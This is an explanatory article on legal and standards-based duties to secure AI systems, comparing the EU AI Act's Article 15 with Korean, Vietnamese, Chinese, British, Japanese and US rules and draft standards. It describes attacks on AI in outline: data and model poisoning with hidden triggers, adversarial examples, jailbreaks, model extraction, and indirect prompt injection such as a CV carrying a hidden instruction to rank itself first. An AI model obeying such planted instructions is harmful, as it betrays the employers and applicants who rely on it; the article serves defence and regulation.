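# National rules on securing AI systems against unauthorised access and manipulation

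## What there is to protect in an AI system, and from what

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer system that infers from its input how to produce an output, such as a prediction, a text or a decision. Most current systems learned to do this from large collections of examples. An attacker can exploit this in ways that older software does not allow, by tampering with the examples, feeding the finished system misleading inputs, or querying it until its outputs reveal information that its owner meant to keep secret. Conventional break-ins and theft are also still possible.

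Governments and standards bodies have responded with rules on AI security. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places a security duty on suppliers of high-risk AI systems, meaning a legal requirement to protect the systems from unauthorised access, manipulation or interference. High-risk systems face stricter rules because of their use, for example in hiring or medical devices. South Korean law calls them "high-impact". Other rules are voluntary, including a code of practice from the British government and technical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

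Most of these rules assign tasks by role. Under the AI Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. A company that sells software for sorting job applications is a provider, and the employer who buys it is a deployer. US state laws use the term "developer" for provider. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European telecommunications standards institute, divides the work between "developers" and "system operators". These correspond only roughly to providers and deployers, because an operator who changes a system can become a provider under the Act, and a firm that builds a model for its own use holds both of ETSI's roles.

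### The assets and their life cycle

In security work, an asset is anything whose loss, exposure or alteration would do damage. The first asset in an AI system is its training data, meaning the text, images or records from which the model learns, including the smaller datasets that later adapt it to a particular task (fine-tuning). Training on these data produces the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

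When a developer builds a product around a model, there are more assets to protect. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which come before whatever the user types. A retrieval store is a collection of documents that the system searches while it answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, gives the example of a financial assistant. Its system prompt tells it to be helpful and concise, and it draws on a company's published results when a user asks about that company's income. Some systems also have tools and accounts, such as access to a mailbox, a database or a web browser, and a system in which a model uses these to carry out tasks is called an AI agent. All of these systems run on ordinary servers, networks and programming interfaces, which have the same weaknesses as any others.

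ETSI divides a system's life into five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The assets enter at different phases, and most need protection until the last one.

| Asset | Design and development | Deployment and maintenance | End of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers collect the data and train on them | New data arrive for retraining and fine-tuning | Secure deletion or handover |
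| Weights | Training produces them | Copies sit on the servers that run the model | Secure deletion of every copy |
| System prompt | Developers write it | Developers and operators revise it | Deletion with other settings |
| Retrieval store | Developers choose its sources | Its contents change from day to day | Deletion or return to the owner |
| Tools and accounts | Developers decide which permissions the system needs | The system acts through them | Withdrawal of access |
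| Servers, networks and interfaces | They hold the data and run the training | They answer users' requests | Wiping or reuse |

Some of ETSI's provisions follow from this timing. Non-public training data must stay in the training and development environments, so that a break-in at the public end of the service does not reach them. Developers and operators who retire a system must securely delete its data and configuration details, because weaknesses can pass from one system to the next. The inventory of assets must include the connections between them, which often cross company boundaries. In generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build the application, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, so no single organisation controls everything in the table.

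### The attacks

Data poisoning is tampering with training data, or with data a system retrieves, so that the system misbehaves. Vassilev and colleagues report that around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to mislead the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter, hoping that later malicious messages would pass. In 2016 Microsoft also released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users corrupted it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. Neither attack needed a break-in, since both systems kept learning from messages that anyone could send. Poisoning is harder when a developer trains a model once, in private, but outsiders can still tamper with training data that developers gather from the open web.

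Model poisoning is tampering with a pre-trained component that someone else then builds into a system. Suppose a small firm downloads a free face-recognition model and adapts it to control the office door. If whoever published the model trained it to accept anyone wearing a certain badge, the firm may never find out. Researchers have shown that such hidden behaviour can survive fine-tuning.

An adversarial example is an input that has been altered, often slightly, to make a model err. Using one is called model evasion, and it does not change the model's training. In the best-known case, small alterations to a stop sign make a vision system read it as a speed limit sign, while a human driver still sees a stop sign.

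Prompt injection works because language models receive their instructions and the material they work on through the same channel, so a sentence in the material can act as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the user types the instruction, for example to make a shop's chatbot ignore the limits in its system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction sits in a document or web page that the system reads. A job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the screening software to rank that CV first. The victim is then the employer who runs the software, and who has typed nothing unusual. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to a decades-old one in databases, in which a program mistakes a visitor's entry in a form for a command.

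Confidentiality attacks extract training data, weights or hidden instructions from a model through its outputs or interface, so the attacker may not need access to any files. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease, someone who can establish from the model's answers that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns that the neighbour has the disease. Other attackers use a model's answers to a long series of queries to build a working imitation of it, often to prepare for stronger attacks, which knowledge of the model's inner workings makes possible.

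Finally, AI systems face the same plain intrusion as any other computer system, such as a thief using an employee's stolen password to copy the weights from a server. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard from two European standards bodies in support of the AI Act, leaves this "conventional cybersecurity" to other standards. The Act itself does not make that separation. Under Recital 76, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, providers of high-risk systems are to take the underlying infrastructure into account as appropriate, so a provider who followed only the draft would cover only part of the duty.

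The boundaries between these classes also differ between sources. If an attacker alters a document in a retrieval store, CEN-CENELEC counts it as data poisoning, because the draft's definition includes data used in retrieval. ETSI limits data poisoning to training datasets. Vassilev and colleagues classify control over material that a model reads while running as indirect prompt injection. A company that reports having defended against data poisoning may have done more or less work, depending on whose definition it used.

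### What an attack damages

Information security classifies damage by three properties, which the AI rules have adopted. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information. CEN-CENELEC defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness". Availability means that authorised users can reach and use a system when they need it. Stealing a model's weights breaches its confidentiality, while poisoning a spam filter damages its integrity. An attacker can reduce availability by flooding a service with requests or, in a variant specific to AI, by sending inputs that require unusually heavy computation and so slow the system down for everyone.

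A single technique, such as indirect prompt injection, can make an assistant leak a user's correspondence, give false answers or stop working. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under all three headings (they say "privacy" where most security specialists say "confidentiality"). For generative AI they add a fourth aim, misuse, in which a user uses prompts to get around the restrictions a model's developer built in (a "jailbreak"). Misuse fits the older scheme poorly because the jailbreaker may be a paying customer entitled to use the service, and the victim may be a third party.

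### Hostile people, accidents and attacks by AI

In the AI Act, security presupposes an adversary. Recital 76 describes cybersecurity as resilience against attempts by "malicious third parties" to alter a system's use, behaviour or performance, or to compromise its security. Robustness, by contrast, concerns errors and unusual conditions. A car that misreads a stop sign because of snow has a robustness problem, but the same misreading caused by a prankster's stickers is a security problem, even though the weakness in the model may be identical. Article 15 covers both robustness and cybersecurity, along with accuracy.

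Researchers commonly use "robustness" for the ability to withstand attacks, which is close to what the Act means by cybersecurity. A single ETSI provision requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as simple inaccuracy. The distinction between attacks and accidental failures matters when something goes wrong, because investigators may need time to learn whether anybody intended it. A definition built on malicious third parties also excludes an AI agent that oversteps its permissions with no outsider involved.

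Attacks by AI are a separate subject from attacks on AI. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft dated 16 December 2025, has three overlapping focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. A security duty belongs in the first area. The first and third can overlap, for example when an attacker takes over an agent through a planted instruction and uses its accounts against other people's systems.

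### Technical and organisational measures

Rules on AI security commonly distinguish between technical and organisational measures. Technical measures are built into software, hardware or the model, such as encryption, access control and input filtering. Organisational measures consist of roles, procedures, training, contracts or records. Many safeguards need both. For example, access controls on a model's weights are of little use if nobody decides who should have access.

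The phrase "technical and organisational measures" is much older than AI regulation. West Germany used it ("Technische und organisatorische Maßnahmen") as the heading of section 6 of its 1977 Federal Data Protection Act, the *Gesetz zum Schutz vor Mißbrauch personenbezogener Daten bei der Datenverarbeitung*. The section required those who processed personal data to take the measures necessary to carry out the act, but only where the effort was reasonably proportionate to the protective purpose. An annex listed ten controls for automated processing. The first was to keep unauthorised people away from the machines, and the last was to arrange the organisation to suit the needs of data protection.

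The phrase had entered European Community law by the mid-1990s and now appears in Article 32 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the GDPR. The article requires organisations that process personal data to "implement appropriate technical and organisational measures", taking into account the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the processing and the risk to people. It names encryption, prompt recovery after an incident and regular testing of the measures, along with the ability to keep systems confidential, intact, available and resilient. What is "appropriate" depends on the case, and the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, tells organisations that no one solution fits all.

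Article 32 of the GDPR already applies to AI systems that process personal data. It is broader than the AI Act's idea of security in that it covers accidental loss as well as hostile acts. But it protects only personal data, so it may not cover a stolen model or a misread road sign, neither of which necessarily involves such data.

ETSI applies the established pairing of technical and organisational measures to AI. Its technical provisions include limits on how fast outsiders can query a model, and cryptographic hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let a recipient check that a model component is authentic. Its organisational provisions include staff training on AI threats, checks on suppliers and a plan for handling incidents. The CEN-CENELEC draft gives organisational measures less weight. It sets out its measures against each attack in the main text but puts recommended organisational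 controls in an annex marked "informative", so a provider can conform without adopting them.

### The kinds of rule

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it binds everyone within its scope. In the European Union, a regulation such as the AI Act or the GDPR is itself legislation and applies directly in every member state. Elsewhere, "regulation" usually means detailed rules that a ministry or agency issues under a statute. A technical standard comes from a standards body and is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. In the EU, a standard that the European Commission requested and cites in the Official Journal is a harmonised standard. A provider who follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume the provider meets the legal requirement the standard covers. An official code sets out what a government expects of organisations, often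 without penalties. Guidance is advice; NIST's attack catalogue, for example, carries a notice that it creates no legal requirement and no defence under any law.

A document's label does not reliably show how binding it is. CEN-CENELEC wrote its draft at the Commission's request, but in May 2026 the draft was still out for comment, and its cover warned against referring to it as a European Standard. ETSI's document is a finished European Standard, but the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for it lists no related directive or regulation. *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (*ISO/IEC 27090*), published on 14 October 2026, is an International Standard that, according to its abstract, provides guidance.

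Texts also move from one category to another. The trade association techUK, in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, traces ETSI's standard to guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies and to the British government's code of practice. The standard turns advice that organisations could ignore into provisions worded with "shall", which a customer can write into a contract.

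## Who must secure AI systems, and how the laws word the duty

A statute can reach suppliers whose customers never ask about security, while a contract clause copied from ETSI's standard binds only the firms that sign it. The European Commission had such suppliers in mind when it proposed the AI Act. In its 2021 impact assessment, it accepted that companies have to make their products work anyway, but argued that legal requirements for accuracy and robustness would force "substandard operators" to improve. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) recount this reasoning in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal analysis of the Act's security provisions.

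Among other governments, some have passed AI statutes, some apply older cybersecurity or data protection law to AI, and some publish voluntary guidance. The statutes differ in whom they bind, what triggers the duty and whether they mention unauthorised access and manipulation.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 16 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must ensure that it meets Article 15. Some systems are high-risk because they are, or are safety components of, regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Others are high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III, in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. A provider who concludes that a system in one of these areas poses no significant risk can treat it as an ordinary system, but must document that assessment. Gmail's spam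 filter and Microsoft's Tay, two early targets of data poisoning, would probably not have been high-risk, so Article 15 would not have applied to them.

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the general duty: high-risk systems must "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art.

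Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistently". Elsewhere it uses "lifetime" without explaining whether that differs from "lifecycle". If a lifecycle runs from design to shutdown, the duty would begin before there was a working system to secure. Yet Article 2(8) exempts development and testing, except for tests in real-world conditions. A possible reading is that providers must consider security while designing a system, even though nobody assesses the result until later.

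Consistency could mean low variance, where variance measures how far results stray from their average. Suppose a provider tests a face-recognition door lock every month with 100 manipulated photographs. If the lock rejects 90 every time, the variance is zero. If it alternates between rejecting 98 and 82, the average is still 90, but each result is 8 away from it, so the variance is 8 squared, or 64. In the months when the lock rejects 82, the other 18 photographs open the door. The Act sets no limit on this variation, and providers cannot eliminate it because training involves random choices.

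Paragraphs 2 and 3 add little on security. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not name cybersecurity. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A different article requires those instructions to cover the system's cybersecurity measures.

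Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include redundancy, such as a backup that takes over when the main system fails. If a system continues to learn after its release, providers must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect the data it learns from next. For instance, a lender's system that rejects everyone from one district never receives the repayment records that would reveal its mistake.

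Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws".

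Article 15 therefore covers manipulation explicitly but access less directly. Copying a model's weights does not alter the model, but Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 5 as protecting confidentiality and availability as well as integrity, and as covering the theft of weights. The paragraph's reference to confidentiality attacks supports this reading, as does the general word "cybersecurity" in paragraph 1. Paragraph 5 does not list prompt injection, but its general opening words should cover it, because an instruction planted in a document alters a system's outputs.

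The phrase "unauthorised third parties" leaves more room for dispute. Recital 76 refers instead to "malicious" third parties, and a security researcher who probes a system without permission may be unauthorised without being malicious. An employee of the provider who sabotages a model is not obviously a third party. A paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot has permission to use it, but not to remove its restrictions. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness, but the legal text does not settle the matter.

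Paragraph 5 also distinguishes "AI specific vulnerabilities" from vulnerabilities in general, without defining either. Nolte and colleagues suggest imagining that the AI model is replaced with a program that follows rules written by people. If the weakness would disappear, it is specific to AI. An altered photograph that fools a face-recognition model would no longer work, for example, but a stolen administrator's password would. Since an AI system also contains databases, sensors and interfaces, they conclude that a provider has to assess each component separately. Good laboratory test results for the model are not enough to show that the whole system complies.

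### Where robustness ends and cybersecurity begins

Paragraphs 4 and 5 divide threats by intention. Suppose a high-risk system learns from its users, as Tay did, and its answers deteriorate. This is a feedback loop under paragraph 4 if ordinary users were careless, but data poisoning under paragraph 5 if users set out to corrupt the system, even though the provider's engineers find the same bad examples in the training data in both cases.

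Which paragraph applies affects how much the provider must do. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against accidents but only "resilient" against attacks, from which Nolte and colleagues infer a slightly stricter standard for accidents. They suggest this is because a provider controls most causes of accidental failure but not its attackers. A stricter standard for attacks would be at least as defensible, since attackers look for the weakest point, while accidental faults occur at random.

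The two paragraphs also differ in that paragraph 4 requires organisational measures, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. The GDPR and the NIS 2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law for organisations in important sectors, both require technical and organisational measures. A provider could therefore argue that Article 15 does not require staff training or supplier checks to protect against attacks. The CEN-CENELEC draft, which puts organisational controls in an informative annex, is compatible with that reading. Nolte and colleagues consider the point unresolved, although they note that Article 26 requires deployers to take both kinds of measure so that they use the system as instructed. That helps protect the system at the deployer's premises, but it does not cover the offices where the provider keeps the training data and weights.

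The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which created a system of security certificates, defines cybersecurity broadly enough to include accidental harm. The cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act is based on a narrower definition. Yet under Article 42, authorities presume that a high-risk system with such a certificate meets this requirement, as far as the certificate covers it.

The confusion comes partly from how the Act developed. An expert group appointed by the Commission treated resistance to attack as part of "technical robustness" in its 2019 ethics guidelines, and the Commission's 2020 white paper did much the same. The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act put attacks under cybersecurity instead, but Recital 27 of the final Act still contains the older usage.

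Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, while the Act's separate rule for the most capable general-purpose models requires an "adequate" one. This difference may matter less than it seems. "Adequate" can suggest a lower standard in English, but the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use one word for both terms, as Nolte and colleagues observe.

### When the European duty begins

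As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force six days earlier and postponed it. The duty will now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as stand-alone recruitment software, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk as products or parts of products. The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were both late, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification.

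The Act will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A system counts as already on the market if the provider sold the first unit of that type and model before that date. A company that sells one copy of its recruitment software in November 2027 can therefore go on selling the same design for years without meeting Article 15. Of these systems, only those intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

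This could discourage some security improvements. A small patch presumably leaves the design unchanged, but a provider who rebuilds an old model to remove a serious weakness may become subject to all the high-risk duties. Neither the amended article nor the recital that explains it makes an exception for changes that improve security.

The regulation also changes which systems Article 15 will cover. It clarifies that a component has a "safety function" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, software that only assists users or improves performance will not automatically count as a safety component, as long as its failure endangers nobody. Software that reduces a lift's electricity use might therefore not count.

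Industrial machinery no longer falls directly under the Act's high-risk requirements. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. It must also decide by 2 August 2027 where other product laws already give equal protection, and in those cases it may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15. Until then, a maker of medical devices may not know how much of Article 15 it will have to follow. The link to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on connected products, is unchanged in substance.

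### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree have applied since 22 January 2026. According to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, the Act binds two kinds of business. "AI developers" develop and supply AI, and "AI deployers" offer products or services that use a developer's AI. These deployers are closer to what EU law calls providers than to what it calls deployers. The Act does not bind "users", the people and organisations that merely receive an AI product or service. An employer that buys recruitment software for its own personnel office will have duties as a deployer under EU law, but appears to be only a user under the Korean Act.

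The duty applies mainly to "high-impact" AI. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines this as systems that can significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in certain areas. These areas include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, recruitment, loans, transport and the assessment of school pupils. A presidential decree can add others. Businesses must check in advance whether their system qualifies.

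Under Article 34, businesses that offer high-impact AI must draw up a risk management plan, prepare explanations of how the system reaches its results, protect users, provide human supervision and keep records for five years. They must also publish the main points, apart from trade secrets. None of these headings mentions intruders or manipulation. Article 32 of the Act adds a separate duty for very large models. Its title in the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025) translation is "Obligation to ensure artificial intelligence safety". The Korean title uses the ordinary word for safety, *anjeon*, rather than the word for security, *boan*.

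Protection against attack appears in lower-level rules. In September 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT published draft notices with more detailed duties. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the draft on high-impact AI included secure data collection and management among the measures that protect users. It also called for algorithms and systems that can resist threats such as adversarial manipulation, and for real-time monitoring of running systems. The ministry intended these measures to complement existing cybersecurity law.

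According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025), South Korea's National AI Committee may add obligations for high-impact AI, so the list of duties can grow without a new statute. This makes the Korean duty easier to change than Article 15 of the EU AI Act, but a business that reads only the Korean Act would not learn that it should defend its model against manipulated inputs.

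The ministry can order a business to correct its failings, but enforcement is light for now. Shin & Kim report a grace period of at least one year, during which the ministry will investigate only exceptional cases, such as loss of life or human rights violations.

### Vietnam, Kazakhstan and China

The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on 1 March 2026. It covers the research, development, provision, deployment and use of AI systems, and sets out rights and obligations for the organisations and individuals involved. According to LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), those who already had systems in operation have 12 to 18 months to comply, depending on the field. Their deadlines therefore fall between March and September 2027, before Article 15 applies to anyone in Europe.

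Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, a law firm's overview, traces many of the Vietnamese law's concepts to the EU AI Act. The duties may still differ, so a provider who has prepared for Article 15 of the EU Act has to check each measure against the Vietnamese law and its implementing rules.

Kazakhstan's president signed a Law on Artificial Intelligence in November 2025, and it came into force in January 2026. It grades systems by risk and places duties, including risk management, on those who own or possess them. Because it covers possession, the law can apply to a company that runs a system it neither developed nor sells. Under the EU AI Act, that company would be a deployer and would not be directly responsible for meeting Article 15.

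China has no general AI statute and relies on its Cybersecurity Law, whose amended version has applied since 1 January 2026. The amendment added an article on AI, which mainly commits the state to support research, improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision. The duty on companies predates the amendment and does not depend on AI. Network operators, including those who provide services over a network, must protect their networks from interference, damage and unauthorised access, and prevent data from being leaked, stolen or altered. This duty covers any company that offers a model online, whatever the model is used for.

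That duty refers to access and tampering more explicitly than Korea's Act does, but it was written for networks and data. It covers breaking into a server to copy a model's weights. It less clearly covers feeding a model a misleading photograph through its normal interface, because no one has entered the network without permission or changed any stored data.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. They require lawful sources of training data and safe, stable service. Services able to influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment. The Chinese word in such rules, *anquan*, means both safety and security. The measures deal in large part with the content a model produces for the public, so passing an assessment does not by itself show that the model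 can withstand an attack.

### Britain, Japan, Singapore and the United States

Britain chose a voluntary code and then worked to turn it into an international standard. The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) is labelled "Guidance" and addresses organisations that develop or deploy AI systems for any purpose. Respondents to a 2024 consultation asked for more help applying the principles, so the government commissioned an implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos. The government planned to submit both documents to ETSI and update its own versions to match the results.

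A voluntary code lets companies that sell in several countries follow one text instead of a separate statute in each. It also covers ordinary systems that Article 15 leaves out. But suppliers that do only what the law requires, which the European Commission worried about in 2021, can ignore it.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in 2025, sets out principles and an expectation that companies will cooperate with government policy, but no detailed security duty. Ministries provide the technical advice. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AI のセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン* (2026), a guideline on technical measures for AI security, divides the work between developers and "providers", the Japanese term for those who offer services built on AI. Under it, developers should train language models to resist improper instructions, and providers should strengthen the system prompt and check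 inputs, outputs and outside data that the system consults. The guideline is voluntary, but it is more specific about prompt injection than any of the statutes above.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published voluntary guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024, with a companion guide to practical measures. The guidelines cover a system from planning to disposal and advise organisations to start with a risk assessment.

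Britain, Singapore and Japan all have binding security rules for AI systems that handle personal data. Britain kept Article 32 of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act requires "reasonable security arrangements" against unauthorised access, copying and modification, among other risks, and Japan's data protection law also requires security measures. These rules require a hospital to protect the patient records on which it trains a model, but they don't require a factory to protect a model that inspects metal parts, even though a competitor might want to steal or sabotage it.

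The United States has no federal law that imposes a general duty to secure AI systems, although the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies whose poor security is unfair to consumers or contradicts the companies' promises. State laws often apply based on the data involved. California's Civil Code, for example, requires businesses that hold residents' personal information to maintain reasonable security against unauthorised access, use and modification. A few states have separate laws for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models.

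### The case for and against open wording

Most of these duties use words such as "appropriate", "reasonable" and "adequate". Legislators have good reason to choose broad terms, because a rule like Article 15 has to cover both a credit-scoring program and a medical scanner, which face different attackers and can do different harm. The rule also has to remain useful when attacks change. Nolte and colleagues stress that no provider can foresee every attack and that attackers adapt to each new defence. A duty to meet the state of the art becomes stricter as defences improve, whereas legislators would have to amend a fixed list of controls.

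Prompt injection supports this argument. It is a central weakness of systems built on language models, but the list in paragraph 5 does not mention it. If the list were closed, providers could claim that they owed no protection against it. The history of data protection also supports the argument. The general phrase in West Germany's 1977 act has become standard in European law, while the act's first specific control, on access to the machines, does not protect against an attacker who sends a model misleading inputs.

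Yet a company that wants to comply has to know when it has done enough. The maker of the door lock described above cannot tell from Article 15 whether stopping 90 of 100 manipulated photographs is appropriate, or whether it must stop 99. Nolte and colleagues point out that the phrase "model flaws" has no settled meaning in machine learning. They acknowledge that the Act is too new for empirical evidence on how companies cope. The postponement is some evidence, though, because the EU's legislators concluded that the high-risk duties could not sensibly begin while standards and guidance were missing.

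BSA, an international software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, made a similar complaint about the Korean law in August 2026, when it responded to a draft notice on the duty for very large models. BSA objects in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026) that the draft places the full duty on any business that brings a model within the law's scope through a "substantial change", without defining the term. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model might then have to assess risks from the original training, although it has never seen the training data. The original developer, whose model was below the threshold, would have no duty under that article.

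BSA has an interest in narrower duties, and it asked the ministry to postpone the notice while an expert group reviews the Act. Its example is still a real difficulty, and it shows that exact figures do not remove uncertainty. The Korean threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used in training. Two companies could do the same calculations and arrive at different totals, because the draft lets businesses leave out operations that made no "substantial contribution" to a model's performance, and BSA complains that this phrase is also undefined.

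The stronger case is for open wording in the statute, with concrete detail in documents that officials or standards bodies can revise more quickly. This works only if the detail is ready before the duty begins and someone keeps it current. Nolte and colleagues warn that standards can also fall behind the technology. A technical standard also cannot clarify every unclear phrase in a statute. Engineers can agree on how many manipulated photographs a lock should reject, but they have no authority to decide whether a disloyal employee is an "unauthorised third party". The legislators could have answered that question in a sentence without tying the law to any technology.

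### The duties side by side

The table leaves out laws that apply only to frontier models.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who is bound | Key words | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Enacted; applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | "appropriate level"; "unauthorised third parties" | Yes, from those dates |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 34 | In force since 22 January 2026; grace period of at least one year | Businesses that offer high-impact AI | Risk management, user protection, human supervision | Yes |
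| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force since 1 March 2026; existing systems have 12 to 18 months | Organisations and individuals involved in AI activities | Obligations from research to use, with concepts from EU law | Yes |
| Kazakhstan, Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force since January 2026 | Owners and possessors of AI systems | Risk management, graded by risk | Yes |
| China, Cybersecurity Law | Amended version in force since 1 January 2026 | Network operators | Interference, damage, unauthorised access; data theft and alteration | Yes |
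| China, interim measures on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | Those who offer generative AI to the public | Safe and stable service; security assessment | Yes |
| UK, AI Cyber Security Code of Practice | Published January 2025 | Nobody; addressed to developers and deployers | Baseline security principles | No |
| Japan, guideline on technical measures for AI security | Published March 2026 | Nobody; addressed to developers and service providers | Resistance to improper instructions; checks on inputs and outputs | No |
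| Singapore, guidelines on securing AI systems | Published October 2024 | Nobody; addressed to organisations that adopt AI | Risk assessment; security from planning to disposal | No |
| United States, federal law | No general AI security duty | Companies in general, under consumer protection law | Unfair or deceptive practices | Only indirectly |
| California, Civil Code | In force | Businesses that hold residents' personal information | "reasonable security"; unauthorised access and modification | Yes, for personal information |

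## How an appropriate level of security is worked out

Rules that require "appropriate" or "reasonable" security leave companies to work out how much protection they must provide. In an example with invented figures, a system that ranks job applications receives 50,000 a month, and 0.5% of them, or 250, contain a hidden instruction to rank that applicant first. If 20% of these attempts succeed, 50 rankings change each month. If the provider reduces the success rate to 2%, five change. From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will require the provider to ensure an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, but it does not specify whether five changed rankings a month is low enough.

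A detailed attempt to turn that word into a list of measures is the CEN-CENELEC draft standard, numbered prEN 18282.

### From circumstances to measures

The draft by CEN-CENELEC leads the provider through a chain of steps: circumstances, assets, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures, tests and documentation.

Circumstances are the specific conditions that enable or shape a risk. In the CV example, anyone can apply, applicants gain from a high ranking, and the employer reads only the applications near the top. The provider then identifies the assets, using the draft's binding annex of AI-specific assets. In this example, the assets include the model, the employer's selection criteria in the system prompt, and the applications themselves.

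The next two clauses cover vulnerabilities and threats separately. The vulnerability is that the model reads the employer's criteria and the applicant's text through the same channel, and the threat is an applicant who exploits this. Separating the two is useful because several attackers can exploit the same weakness. A recruitment agency, for instance, might plant instructions in all its clients' CVs. Both clauses end by linking their results to each other and to the measures, so that a provider can trace a measure back to the weakness and the attack that justify it.

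The provider then estimates the risk, which the draft defines as a combination of the size of a loss and its probability. In the CV example, the probability is fairly easy to express, but the size of the loss depends on whose loss counts. The draft's general definition of risk, taken from the AI Act, refers to the probability and severity of harm. Its definition of cybersecurity risk, taken from the Cyber Resilience Act, has a note that refers to harm "to an organization". An employer who interviews five unsuitable people loses a few hours, while an honest applicant who drops off the shortlist may miss out on a job. A provider who relied on the note would probably rate the risk as low. Since the AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, the applicant's loss should count as well.

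The results of these steps feed into the wider risk management process that the AI Act requires for every high-risk system. That process has its own draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

Once the provider knows the relevant risks, it selects measures from a grid of five kinds of attack and five tasks. Preventing an attack means stopping it from succeeding, and detecting it means noticing the attack or the attempt. Responding means acting while the attack is under way, and resolving means removing its cause. Controlling means limiting or containing the consequences over time, which is narrower than the usual meaning of "control" in security work. The rows and columns below come from the draft, while the entries illustrate what each task could involve.

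| Attack | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Check where data come from | Look for suspicious groups of examples | Stop using the suspect source | Remove the examples and retrain | Cap each source's share of the data |
| Model poisoning | Verify a model's origin | Search for hidden triggers | Take the component out of service | Replace it with a clean one | Restrict what the component can do |
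| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Train on manipulated inputs | Flag unusual inputs | Pass them to a person | Correct the weakness | Require a second check for important decisions |
| Confidentiality attacks | Keep secrets out of training data | Notice long series of similar queries | Slow or block the account | Retrain without the exposed data | Reduce the detail in outputs |
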